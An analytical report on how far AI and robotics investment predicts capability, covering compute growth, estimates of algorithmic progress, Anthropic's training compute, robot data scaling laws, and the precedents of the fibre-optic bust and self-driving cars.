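Suppose the world's stock was 100 units at the end of 2024. It tripled in 2025, so companies added about 200 units, ignoring the few old chips they retired. The next table shows how the stock would change at three rates of installation in 2026.

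| New chips in 2026 | Stock at the end of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5 times as much computing as in 2025 | 800 | 2.7-fold |
| The same as in 2025 | 500 | 1.7-fold |
| Half as much as in 2025 | 400 | 1.3-fold |

The top row is closest to what has happened. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. Epoch AI puts the average since 2022 higher, at about 3.3-fold a year.

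A fall in investment slows the growth of computing long before it reduces the total. Even if a crash led companies to halve their installations, as in the bottom row, developers would have a third more computing at the end of the year than at the start.

Total capex can also fail to reflect a change in what companies buy. Hyperscalers' capex fell 3% in 2023, but You describes a surge in the computing power of AI chips sold that year. Hyperscalers presumably spent money on AI chips that they would otherwise have spent on ordinary servers, and other customers bought chips too.

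### Estimating algorithmic progress

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly methods improve. This requires a measure of capability that covers several years, but models soon reach the top score on any one test. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a statistical model that puts each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4 is at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

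They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the gain from more compute when the method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families. Each family shares one training method, so differences within it should come from compute. They used the average k, 0.168, to calculate b for other models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading ones. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

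By the same equation, doubling the training compute with no change in methods adds 0.12 to capability, and a tenfold increase adds 0.39. Getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without better methods would have taken about 500 times as much compute.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain because k is.

| Llama family | k | Fall in compute needed, per year | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
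| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. All three families also predate the reasoning models that now lead the field. Developers train reasoning models extensively by trial and error, and more compute may improve them by a different amount.

### A worked example

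Analysts expect hyperscalers' capex to grow about 1.9-fold in 2026. If we assume for now that computing grows at the same rate as capex and that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows about 11-fold (1.9 × 6).

Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so it makes sense to divide up the growth using logarithms. The natural logarithm of 1.9, the growth factor from spending, is 0.64, and that of 6, the remaining growth factor, is 1.79. Spending therefore accounts for 0.64 of the combined 2.43, or 26%.

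That calculation understates the contribution of computing, because developers use the whole stock of chips, not just those bought with one year's capex. The table repeats the calculation with other growth rates, and with the lower and higher estimates of algorithmic progress from the Llama families.

| Measure of computing | Growth | Share if methods improve 4-fold | 6-fold | 20-fold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
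| Hyperscalers' capex, 2026 | 1.9-fold | 32% | 26% | 18% |
| Computing capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold | 41% | 35% | 24% |
| Stock of chips, average since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 46% | 40% | 28% |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | 54% | 47% | 35% |

With the sixfold estimate, computing accounts for between a quarter and a half of the growth. The last row is the most relevant to the models of the past few years and is consistent with the capability scores. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose by 0.55 a year. Better methods account for about 0.30 of that, which leaves 0.25, or 45%, for extra training compute. The stock of chips is a better guide to the coming years, because training compute can't grow faster than the stock does for long.

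The example ignores that prices change and that part of the capex pays for buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. It includes researchers' work and training data only through algorithmic efficiency. It also treats computing and methods as independent, which they aren't.

Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A new method might save only 10% in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A developer that never built larger clusters would hardly notice that the method worked. The fourfold gain depends on both the method and the computing, so it can't be divided between them. Ho and colleagues assume that a method helps equally at every scale, because they didn't have enough data to test this. If many methods work like Davidson's example,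 the percentages in the table understate what investment contributes.

### Would capability keep rising without more computing?

Ho and colleagues also projected that if capability keeps rising by 0.55 a year, the leading models would gain 1.65 in the three years to October 2028, about three times the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that such models could do tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

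If training compute stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same pace, the three-year gain would be about 0.9, a little over half of what is otherwise expected. The gain could be smaller if researchers also had less compute for experiments.

This kind of forecast doesn't use spending, and changes in AI methods can make it inaccurate. Ho and colleagues found that an extrapolation from September 2024 would have been slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived just afterwards. Looking back, they found that from April 2024 the yearly gain roughly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69. Their test for acceleration isn't very reliable, since it gave a false positive in 38% of simulations that contained none.

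*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of forum notes begun in 2024, looks at the laboratories separately. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same change of method, large-scale training by trial and error, a year later. If so, the timing of each company's acceleration depended more on when it adopted the method than on how much the industry spent.

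### How much computing do the best models need?

Anthropic has given the clearest evidence that large spending doesn't have to mean enormous training runs. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available at the time. Outside estimates of its training compute have usually been too high.

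Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the Claude models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

"Most" allows for exceptions, and the largest models could be among them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), thinks Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The figure includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic isn't leaving out a large part of the work.

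Other developers seem to use more computation than Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra has the highest published estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data, and the seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Yet Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on Epoch AI's index of capability in November 2026. The comparison is incomplete because about half of the notable models in the data, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

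If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for recent models, they have probably underestimated algorithmic progress. Under the equation that Ho and colleagues used, reaching the same capability with less compute implies a better method. Their sixfold estimate would then be too low, and so would the share of growth attributed to methods in the worked example.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would also cost little compared with what Anthropic spends. At the chip prices Denain and Wu used for the Chinese laboratories, it would cost about $220 million, with a range of $120 million to $560 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so one such run would be about 2% of that quarter's spending. Training by trial and error uses chips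 less efficiently, so a run that relied heavily on it would cost more, but still a small part of the total.

Most of Anthropic's spending on computing must therefore go to serving customers and to research other than final training runs. A company can quadruple its spending in a year without making its largest training run any bigger.

### Money also pays for experiments

Computing still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the finding that laboratories spend most of their research computing on things other than final runs. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, and the value of many methods becomes clear only in large experiments, so algorithmic progress depends partly on investment.

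Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this, which comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Labour includes the work of AI systems as well as people. Doubling both computing and labour doubles the pace. Doubling only the computing raises it by 37%, and doubling only the labour raises it by 46%. Both are needed because research involves coming up with ideas and using chips to find out which ones work.

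The formula matters for a disagreement about how much AI itself has sped up AI development at Anthropic. The research organisation METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). Tadepalli reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, but argues that the true share is less than half after accounting for growth in research computing.

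A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year. If its research computing grew as much and its labour not at all, the formula gives a pace 1.9 times as fast (4^0.45 ≈ 1.9), which alone would explain nearly the whole doubling. This estimate is probably too high, because customers may have used much of the new computing, part of the extra spending may have gone on higher prices, and discoveries tend to get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

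Outsiders can't settle the question with the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But both explanations involve investment, because Anthropic needs chips to run the AI systems that help its researchers.

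Comparisons between companies also suggest that more investment leads to more capable AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' computing power probably can't keep up through better methods. Well-funded laboratories also have excellent researchers and can run more experiments, and two of them, OpenAI and Google, developed many of the most important methods, including reasoning models.

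Smaller laboratories gain a lot from copying. They can reproduce methods that a leading laboratory has shown to work, or train their own models on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing a laboratory needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

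In the equation from Ho and colleagues, a tenfold difference in training compute corresponds to a difference of 0.39 in capability, or about eight months of progress at 0.55 a year. In mid-2026, the best models with freely downloadable weights were only four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the developers of the open models had about a tenth of the leaders' training compute, they made up roughly half of the expected eight-month gap by other means.

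Some of the benefit of one company's investment goes to competitors that copy its work. This weakens the link between a company's spending and its position among its competitors, but not between total spending and the general capability of AI. If the leading companies stopped paying for experiments, the others would soon have less to copy.

### The falling price of the same capability

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of getting an AI model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They calculated the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

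| Kind of fall | Factor per year |
|---|---:|
| Average | 13 |
| Game-based puzzles | 7–10 |
| Mathematics | 16–19 |
| Soon after a model first reaches a score | 75 |
| Two years later | 4.7 |

Roodman and Bye write that the cost of a score fell six times as fast as the price of computing. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, the price of computing fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year, close to the 1.6-fold gain in computing per dollar of capex in 2025. Cheaper hardware would then explain only about a sixth of the fall in the cost of a score, and better methods and smaller models must explain much of the rest.

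Competition also explains some of the fall in price. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium when they first reach a new level, and that rivals then force the price down. Nils Lehr, in a comment on the article, adds that AI companies make losses, so investors are paying for part of what customers use. The 13-fold figure is therefore not an estimate of algorithmic progress and shouldn't replace the sixfold one. It also concerns the cost of using a model, while Ho and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train one.

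Making AI cheaper to use still helps research, because a laboratory can run more agents on the same chips. But it also makes a lead in capability less valuable, because an investor who pays for a new level of performance may have only a year or two before others offer it for a hundredth of the price.

### Dearer memory

When prices rise, spending can grow much faster than the amount of computing it buys. Under TrendForce's forecasts for 2026, the large cloud companies will spend $47 of every $100 on memory, at about 3.7 times the previous year's prices. A year earlier, the same memory would have cost about $13, and the whole $100 of equipment about $66. The forecast 106% growth in capex therefore corresponds to only about 35% more equipment, which is close to TrendForce's forecast of 32% growth in AI server shipments.

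The result depends heavily on memory's share, which TrendForce may have overestimated. If the share is 30%, the quantity of equipment grows by about 60%. Companies with long contracts may also pay less than the latest price. But under either assumption, much of the extra spending in 2026 buys no extra computing.

Newer chips have kept computing power per dollar from falling. If the total computing power of new chips grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with the recent trend, while capex grew 1.9-fold, each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing power as in 2025. In 2025, the gain was 1.6-fold.

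Operations per second also measure only part of what newer chips can do. Running a model for customers depends heavily on how quickly chips move data to and from memory and to each other. Li combined these features in an index and found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The past year's investment may therefore have expanded the use of AI more than the size of training runs.

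### Computing for customers

Developers have to divide their chips between research and serving customers, and the customers' share may be growing. Demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

Suppose a developer's total computing power grows 2.6-fold in a year, but the share it uses for research and training falls from a half to a third. The computing power used for research and training then grows only 1.7-fold. If the share fell to a fifth instead, that computing power would grow by only 4%.

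Companies seldom publish how they allocate their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives outside estimates for five leading developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report the allocation themselves. Regular reports of this kind would do more to connect investment with capability than another forecast of capital spending.

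Serving customers uses computing that could go to research, but the revenue pays for more chips. Chips that are good at serving customers are also useful for training by trial and error, because much of that training consists of generating answers.

### Overbuilding and the fibre-optic boom

Companies may also build more than anyone needs. In the American telecoms boom of the late 1990s, investors were right about the technology but still lost a great deal of money.

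After the United States deregulated telecoms in 1996, companies invested more than $500 billion in five years, by the usual estimate, in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. Much of the money was borrowed. Many companies relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic about 2,000 times in three years, compared with eight times for doubling every year.

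Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light through the same fibre. A leading system could carry about 40 gigabits a second on one fibre in 1996 and about 1.6 terabits around 2000, a 40-fold increase. Traffic that doubled every year would have grown 16-fold in those four years. Where a cable already existed, telecoms companies could have carried that growth by replacing the equipment at each end.

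By 2002, less than 5% of American optical fibre was in use, according to industry estimates. Global Crossing went bankrupt that January with about $12 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom, which had $107 billion of assets, went bankrupt in July. It was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

The investment made the internet more capable, but later than investors expected, and most of the benefit went to people other than the investors. Cheap capacity helped online video spread in the following years. Spending in 2000 would have been a good sign that networks would eventually carry far more data, but a very poor guide to traffic or profits in 2002.

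Algorithmic progress could let AI companies meet demand with fewer chips, as better optical equipment let telecoms companies meet demand with less fibre. Chips also age much faster than fibre. After five years unused, a fibre can still carry traffic for decades, but a chip with a useful life of six years has lost most of its value. If AI companies overbuild, they will therefore leave much less for later users than the telecoms companies did.

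So far there is little sign of idle chips. Sevilla finds that demand is outgrowing supply, the opposite of what happened with fibre. But part of today's demand comes from laboratories that depend on investors, and it could fall quickly if they withdrew.

A glut of chips would also affect capability differently from a glut of fibre, because laboratories can use spare chips for experiments straight away, whereas unused fibre did nothing until someone had data to send. If a crash made computing cheap, laboratories that still had money could do more research, even while the companies that bought the chips lost money.

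## What does robotics spending say about what robots will be able to do?

Robotics spending is a weak guide to what robots will be able to do. A shortage of training data limits robotics more than a shortage of computing power does, and collecting data is slow even with plenty of money. Self-driving cars reached large-scale service about four years after funding peaked, and some well-funded companies gave up in the meantime. General AI models could also speed up progress in robotics, but spending on them is counted in AI budgets rather than robotics budgets.

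### What robots can do now

In *Where Autonomy Works*, written for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) evaluated robots on 14 tasks. For each task, they looked for the best-performing robot of any shape and assessed its success rate, speed, cost and "transfer", meaning how well it handles objects and places that weren't in its training. They excluded robots that follow a fixed script or a remote operator, which rules out most of the world's 5 million industrial robots. They then placed each task at one of five stages.

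| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot projects | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse, inspecting things underwater |

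Half of the tasks are in the bottom two stages. The success rates behind the ratings come mostly from the robot makers, and test conditions differed between companies.

| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---:|---|
| Picking items in a warehouse | over 99% | Similar or faster |
| Folding napkins (DYNA) | 99.4% | 60% |
| Sorting packages (Figure) | 95% | About a quarter |
| Folding jeans and similar items (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | A tenth or less |
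| Household challenges such as turning a key (Physical Intelligence) | 52% on average | About a fifth, for the key |

Robots do well where people can control the surroundings or where small errors are harmless. Amazon can arrange a warehouse around its picking robot. A delivery robot can drift 10 centimetres off course without causing trouble, but a robot reaching for a glass would miss it or knock it over with an error that size.

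Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transferring a robot's skills to new tasks and places. Most demonstrations show a robot that its developers have tuned for one task in one place. Physical Intelligence is a partial exception, because its robot has folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. Slowness matters less, because a robot that works 20 hours a day at 60% of human speed can do as much as a person does in 12 hours.

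Robots do worse in broad tests than in companies' own demonstrations, presumably because companies choose tasks their robots have practised. Stanford's latest AI Index found that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026).

Still, robots have improved faster than some experts expected. The designer of the household challenges said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence's robot learned to use a key by sight, although he had thought the task would require a sense of touch.

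### Robot models use little computing power

Epoch AI found that the largest models for manipulation (handling objects) typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields. It estimated training compute for 26 models tested on real robots, and fitted a trend to the 14 that were among the five largest to date when they appeared. On 6 August 2025, the robot trend stood at about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 2 × 10²⁶ for frontier AI. Given the uncertainty in the robot trend alone, the share could be anywhere from roughly 0.3% to 5%.

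Even 1% overstates the training done specifically for robots, because Epoch AI also counted the training of any language or vision model that a robot model builds on. Among the ten models whose robot training it could count separately, the largest run was Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, at about 10²³ operations. That would cost about $220,000 at the central chip prices Denain and Wu used for Chinese laboratories. Physical Intelligence raised $1 billion in 2026, so a shortage of money can't explain such small training runs.

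Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence. Many of the best robot models come from laboratories that also train far larger language models, so these developers could use more compute if they knew how to benefit from it. The sample has gaps, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, whose compute Epoch AI couldn't estimate. However, a search in July 2025 found no convincing evidence of larger training runs than those it had counted.

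Larger robot models have since appeared. Amazon's has 62 billion parameters, while Chiam and colleagues put most leading robot models at 5 billion to 14 billion. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data, so Amazon's model would have needed about 25 trillion tokens to reach 1% of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Language models can train on that much text, so Amazon may have reached 1%, but is unlikely to have gone far beyond that.

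### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet. Nobody had recorded robot movements on a similar scale, so robot developers have to produce most of their data themselves. The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the movements. One robot can't produce more than 24 hours of data a day, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt.

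Cheaper methods collect data without robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes how the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi gathered more than 100,000 hours of data from people using handheld grippers with cameras. Over about two weeks, a general AI model then described what happened in each clip. Xiaomi added about 10,000 hours of other data, mostly from its own robots, to teach its robotics model to control real robots.

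To measure the effect of more data, Xiaomi trained versions of its 5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of the handheld recordings. It then tested each version on four tidying and packing tasks in rooms that were not in the training data.

| Hours of handheld data | Success rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

A larger model helped too. With 20,000 hours of data, the success rate was 61% for the smallest model (2.6 billion parameters) and 79% for the largest (10.5 billion). But in Xiaomi's tests of how accurately the models predicted movements, the amount of data made more difference than model size.

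Other researchers have also found that robots do better with more training data. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success rates on three kinds of robot kept rising as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. In *UniWAM* (2026), robots completed 35% of an unfamiliar task on average with 250 hours of training data and 67% with 5,000. Adding video of people doing tasks made the robots worse when there was little robot data, but began to help once there were about 1,000 hours of it.

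Video recorded from a person's own viewpoint is probably the cheapest large source of training data. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 71.2% on a simulated test after training on 100 hours of such video, and 80.0% after 10,000 hours. That is an average gain of 4.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video, so further gains become more expensive.

### How much data would a reliable robot need?

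Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers and described how errors fall as data grows:

error rate = (A ÷ data)^α + E

Here A sets the scale, α sets how quickly errors fall, and E is the error that remains however much data there is. If we ignore E, which makes the answer too optimistic, halving the error rate takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. The table uses their median values of α.

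| Tasks | α | Data needed to halve errors | Data needed to cut errors from 25% to 1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 0.377 | 6 times as much | 5,000 times |
| All | 0.217 | 24 times | 2.8 million times |
| Unfamiliar | 0.113 | 460 times | over 2 trillion times |

By the same method, halving errors takes 56 times as many parameters or 736 times as much compute. These estimates are rough, because the studies used different tests and often compared results at only two or three amounts of data. The compute estimate comes from a single paper.

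Xiaomi's results are better than the median. Its error rate fell from 47% to 25% when the data grew eightfold, so α is about 0.30. At that rate, reaching 99% success would take about 800 million hours of data. At an invented price of $30 an hour, the experiment's 20,000 hours would cost $600,000 and the 800 million hours would cost $24 billion, slightly more than all the robotics funding F-Prime counted for 2025.

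The $24 billion figure extrapolates 40,000-fold from one small experiment, so it is not a reliable forecast. But it suggests that companies won't reach 99% just by paying for more of the same recordings.

Companies can get robots working for much less money by narrowing the task. DYNA's robots fold towels and napkins rather than every kind of clothing. Xiaomi adapted its model to four new tasks, including refilling a printer, with an average of less than ten hours of extra data per task. The model succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 40% for a Physical Intelligence model given the same data.

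Hours of data are a poor measure of progress for several other reasons. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) says robot recordings resemble each other, which means much of a large dataset works like repeated data. It also cites the start-up Generalist AI, which trained models on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation and found that the small ones eventually stopped improving. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats the variety of a robot's training and its precision as largely independent, so a robot trained in a thousand kitchens may still struggle to push a plug into a socket.

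Existing scaling laws could also underestimate how much robots in regular use will improve. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that these laws mostly describe training before deployment, or extra computation during a task. They don't cover a robot that keeps learning new skills after deployment. If robots can do that reliably, paying customers will supply some of the training data.

### The computer has to fit the robot

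A robot has to react before the world around it changes, and its manufacturer has to pay for a computer in every machine. A language model can run on as many chips as its developer can afford, and a slow answer is still useful. Chiam and colleagues therefore argue that the hardware a manufacturer can afford limits the robot's model, whereas developers of language models choose hardware to suit the model.

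Nvidia's best robot computer, Jetson Thor, has about a tenth of the computing power of one B200 data-centre chip. Nvidia's DreamZero model needed two data-centre chips larger than the B200 to update its instructions about seven times a second. On a Thor, it would make less than one update a second.

A data-centre chip wouldn't work inside a humanoid robot. The chip draws about 1.3 kilowatts, which alone would drain the robot's 2-kilowatt-hour battery in an hour and a half, and it needs liquid cooling.

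Money can ease this limit by letting developers train a small model for longer and chip makers improve robot computers. If computing performance per dollar keeps improving about 1.5-fold a year, a computer at Thor's price would match today's B200 in about six years. To be usable in a robot, it would also have to use much less power than the B200.

A robot can also send its camera images to a data centre. A large model there plans the task, and a small model on board controls the movements. Robots would then benefit directly from spending on AI data centres, but they would need a fast connection and a way to stop safely when the connection failed.

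### What happened with self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best test so far of whether funding predicts what robots can do, because investors paid for them years before they worked well. By F-Prime's count, their funding fell from $9.6 billion in 2021 to $1.5 billion in 2023, and has since risen and fallen with Waymo's large funding rounds.

By its own count, Waymo passed 1 million miles without a human driver in January 2023 and 100 million in July 2025. Its service therefore began to grow quickly in 2023, when funding was far below its 2021 level. Someone who judged the technology by its funding would have expected too much from it in 2021 and too little in 2023.

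Some of the money produced no lasting service. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022. General Motors later ended its robotaxi programme, Cruise, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Between 2021 and 2025 the two best-funded companies on F-Prime's list raised similar amounts, $8.1 billion and $7.3 billion, yet F-Prime considers Waymo the only Western company with meaningful deployments.

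By September 2026 Waymo was running a commercial service in 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from the regulator's data that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, a record for the state.

Waymo reached 100 million driverless miles about four years after funding for self-driving cars peaked in 2021. If general-purpose robots followed the same schedule after their funding tripled in 2025, they would be in wide use around 2029. Counting from 2009, when Google started the project that became Waymo, the delay was 16 years.

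Self-driving cars are only one example, which isn't enough to establish a general rule. General-purpose robots could take longer to develop, because driving is mainly navigation, which is easier for robots than handling objects. They could also arrive sooner, because today's AI is far better than what car developers had in 2021, and mistakes in tasks like folding towels don't kill anyone.

Venture funding figures also omit much of the money that mattered. Google paid for Waymo's early years itself. F-Prime lists one company with 200 million driverless miles, evidently Waymo, and another with 186 million, almost certainly China's Baidu. F-Prime's funding series does not include Baidu at all.

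### Could general AI models speed up robotics?

*How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), by Amelia Michael for the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues that robots could improve much faster than past robotics research suggests. Better language models currently do little for robots, because robot developers mostly use small, free models to understand instructions and recognise objects, and those already do this well enough. Figure's robot model, for example, builds on one with 7 billion parameters.

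Michael thinks this could change once general models pass some threshold of ability. They might control robots themselves, probably by giving instructions to smaller models that handle the movements. Or they might help researchers train better robot models, in three ways:

- **Simulation:** General models could build more realistic virtual worlds for robots to practise in. Current simulators handle friction and delicate contact badly.
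- **Existing video:** They could work out which movements a robot would need to copy what people do in ordinary videos.
- **New methods:** They could invent training methods that need much less real-world data.

If any of these worked well enough, robotics companies wouldn't have to collect hundreds of millions of hours of recordings. Judging by robotics spending alone would then underestimate what robots will be able to do, because AI budgets would fund much of the relevant research. Hyperscalers spent roughly $210 billion to $310 billion on AI equipment in 2025. If 1% of that benefits robots, it adds $2 billion to $3 billion, a third to a half of what general-purpose robotics companies raised that year.

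Tests at Anthropic give this argument some support. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general models could control simulated robots and a real four-legged one. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines most of the tests, scores rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

The models still did badly when they had to direct a robot arm's movements themselves, completing at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks. None could make a humanoid stand up. They were also 200 to 400 times too slow to keep a legged robot balanced in real time, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked out each move.

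General models did much better when a specialised robot model proposed the movements and the general model supervised. On familiar tasks, this combination still did worse than the robot model alone. But on three new tasks that the robot model couldn't do by itself, Mythos Preview completed a significant share. Giving Mythos Preview a simple pointing tool that identified objects and gave their distance raised its success without a robot model from 6% to 32% on ten tasks. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so these results probably understate what general models can do now.

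Michael is right that general AI could make robotics cheaper. In Xiaomi's project, for example, a general model took two weeks to label 100,000 hours of recordings, which people could hardly have done by hand. But nobody has yet shown that general AI can replace most real-world data.

### Data, hardware and factories

Michael accepts that robots may need more physical data than a general model can infer. AI agents that write software are already very useful in neighbouring fields but haven't dramatically sped up robotics, which could mean that the missing information isn't in any existing text or video. If so, robotics spending would matter a great deal, because a company can collect physical data faster by buying more robots.

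Better software also doesn't fix hardware problems. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a battery. A better model might waste less energy, but it can't make a worn gearbox last longer. Engineers have to use parts to find out how long they last, which takes time even with plenty of money.

Even if the software were perfect tomorrow, factory capacity would limit the number of robots. Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. If the total for the year is 60,000 and production then doubles annually, makers will produce about a million humanoids in 2030. If production instead quadruples each year, roughly the growth rate in the first half of 2026, they will reach that number in 2028.

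This objection concerns the number of robots, not what each one can do. It is also weaker for robot arms, because factories already have millions of them. Berman and colleagues think a general model could plausibly control a fixed arm in a laboratory or a small factory, since an arm doesn't fall over while it waits for the model's output. Many older arms would need cameras and new controllers first.

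### Better indicators than funding

Funding can rise long before customers start buying, as it did for humanoid robots in 2025. Figures from robots at work are more useful than funding for judging what robots will be able to do, particularly when customers rather than manufacturers publish them.

**Repeat orders** show that a customer found a robot worth its price. A first order may only pay for a trial. According to F-Prime, Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, or about 72 an hour. That is useful evidence of endurance, but a large second order from BMW would be better evidence of value. Orders from a robot maker's owner or investors are weaker evidence, because those buyers may have other reasons to buy.

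**Human interventions per hour** measure how independent a robot is. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, but remote operators had to take over in many unusual situations. The count should include remote help, which visitors don't see.

**Cost per task** combines reliability, speed and price:

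cost per task = (robot's cost per hour + interventions per hour × cost of each) ÷ tasks completed per hour

Suppose a robot works for 18,000 hours before it wears out and folds 40 shirts an hour, about the rate DYNA has demonstrated. Each intervention takes five minutes of a worker's time at $30 an hour, or $2.50. The robot prices below are the average price of a humanoid in 2025 and the price UBTECH's customers paid. Electricity, repairs and installation would add to the cost.

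| Price of robot | Interventions per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per shirt |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $24,000 | 10 | $26.33 | 66 cents |
| $24,000 | 1 | $3.83 | 10 cents |
| $109,000 | 1 | $8.56 | 21 cents |

Folding a shirt with the expensive robot, which needs help once an hour, costs a third as much as with the cheap robot, which needs help ten times an hour. Falling intervention rates are therefore better evidence of usefulness than falling robot prices.

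How a task is defined also matters. Hubbard reports that Waymo drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger, so each mile with a passenger costs almost twice as much as each mile driven. Neither the funding nor the number of rides shows this difference.

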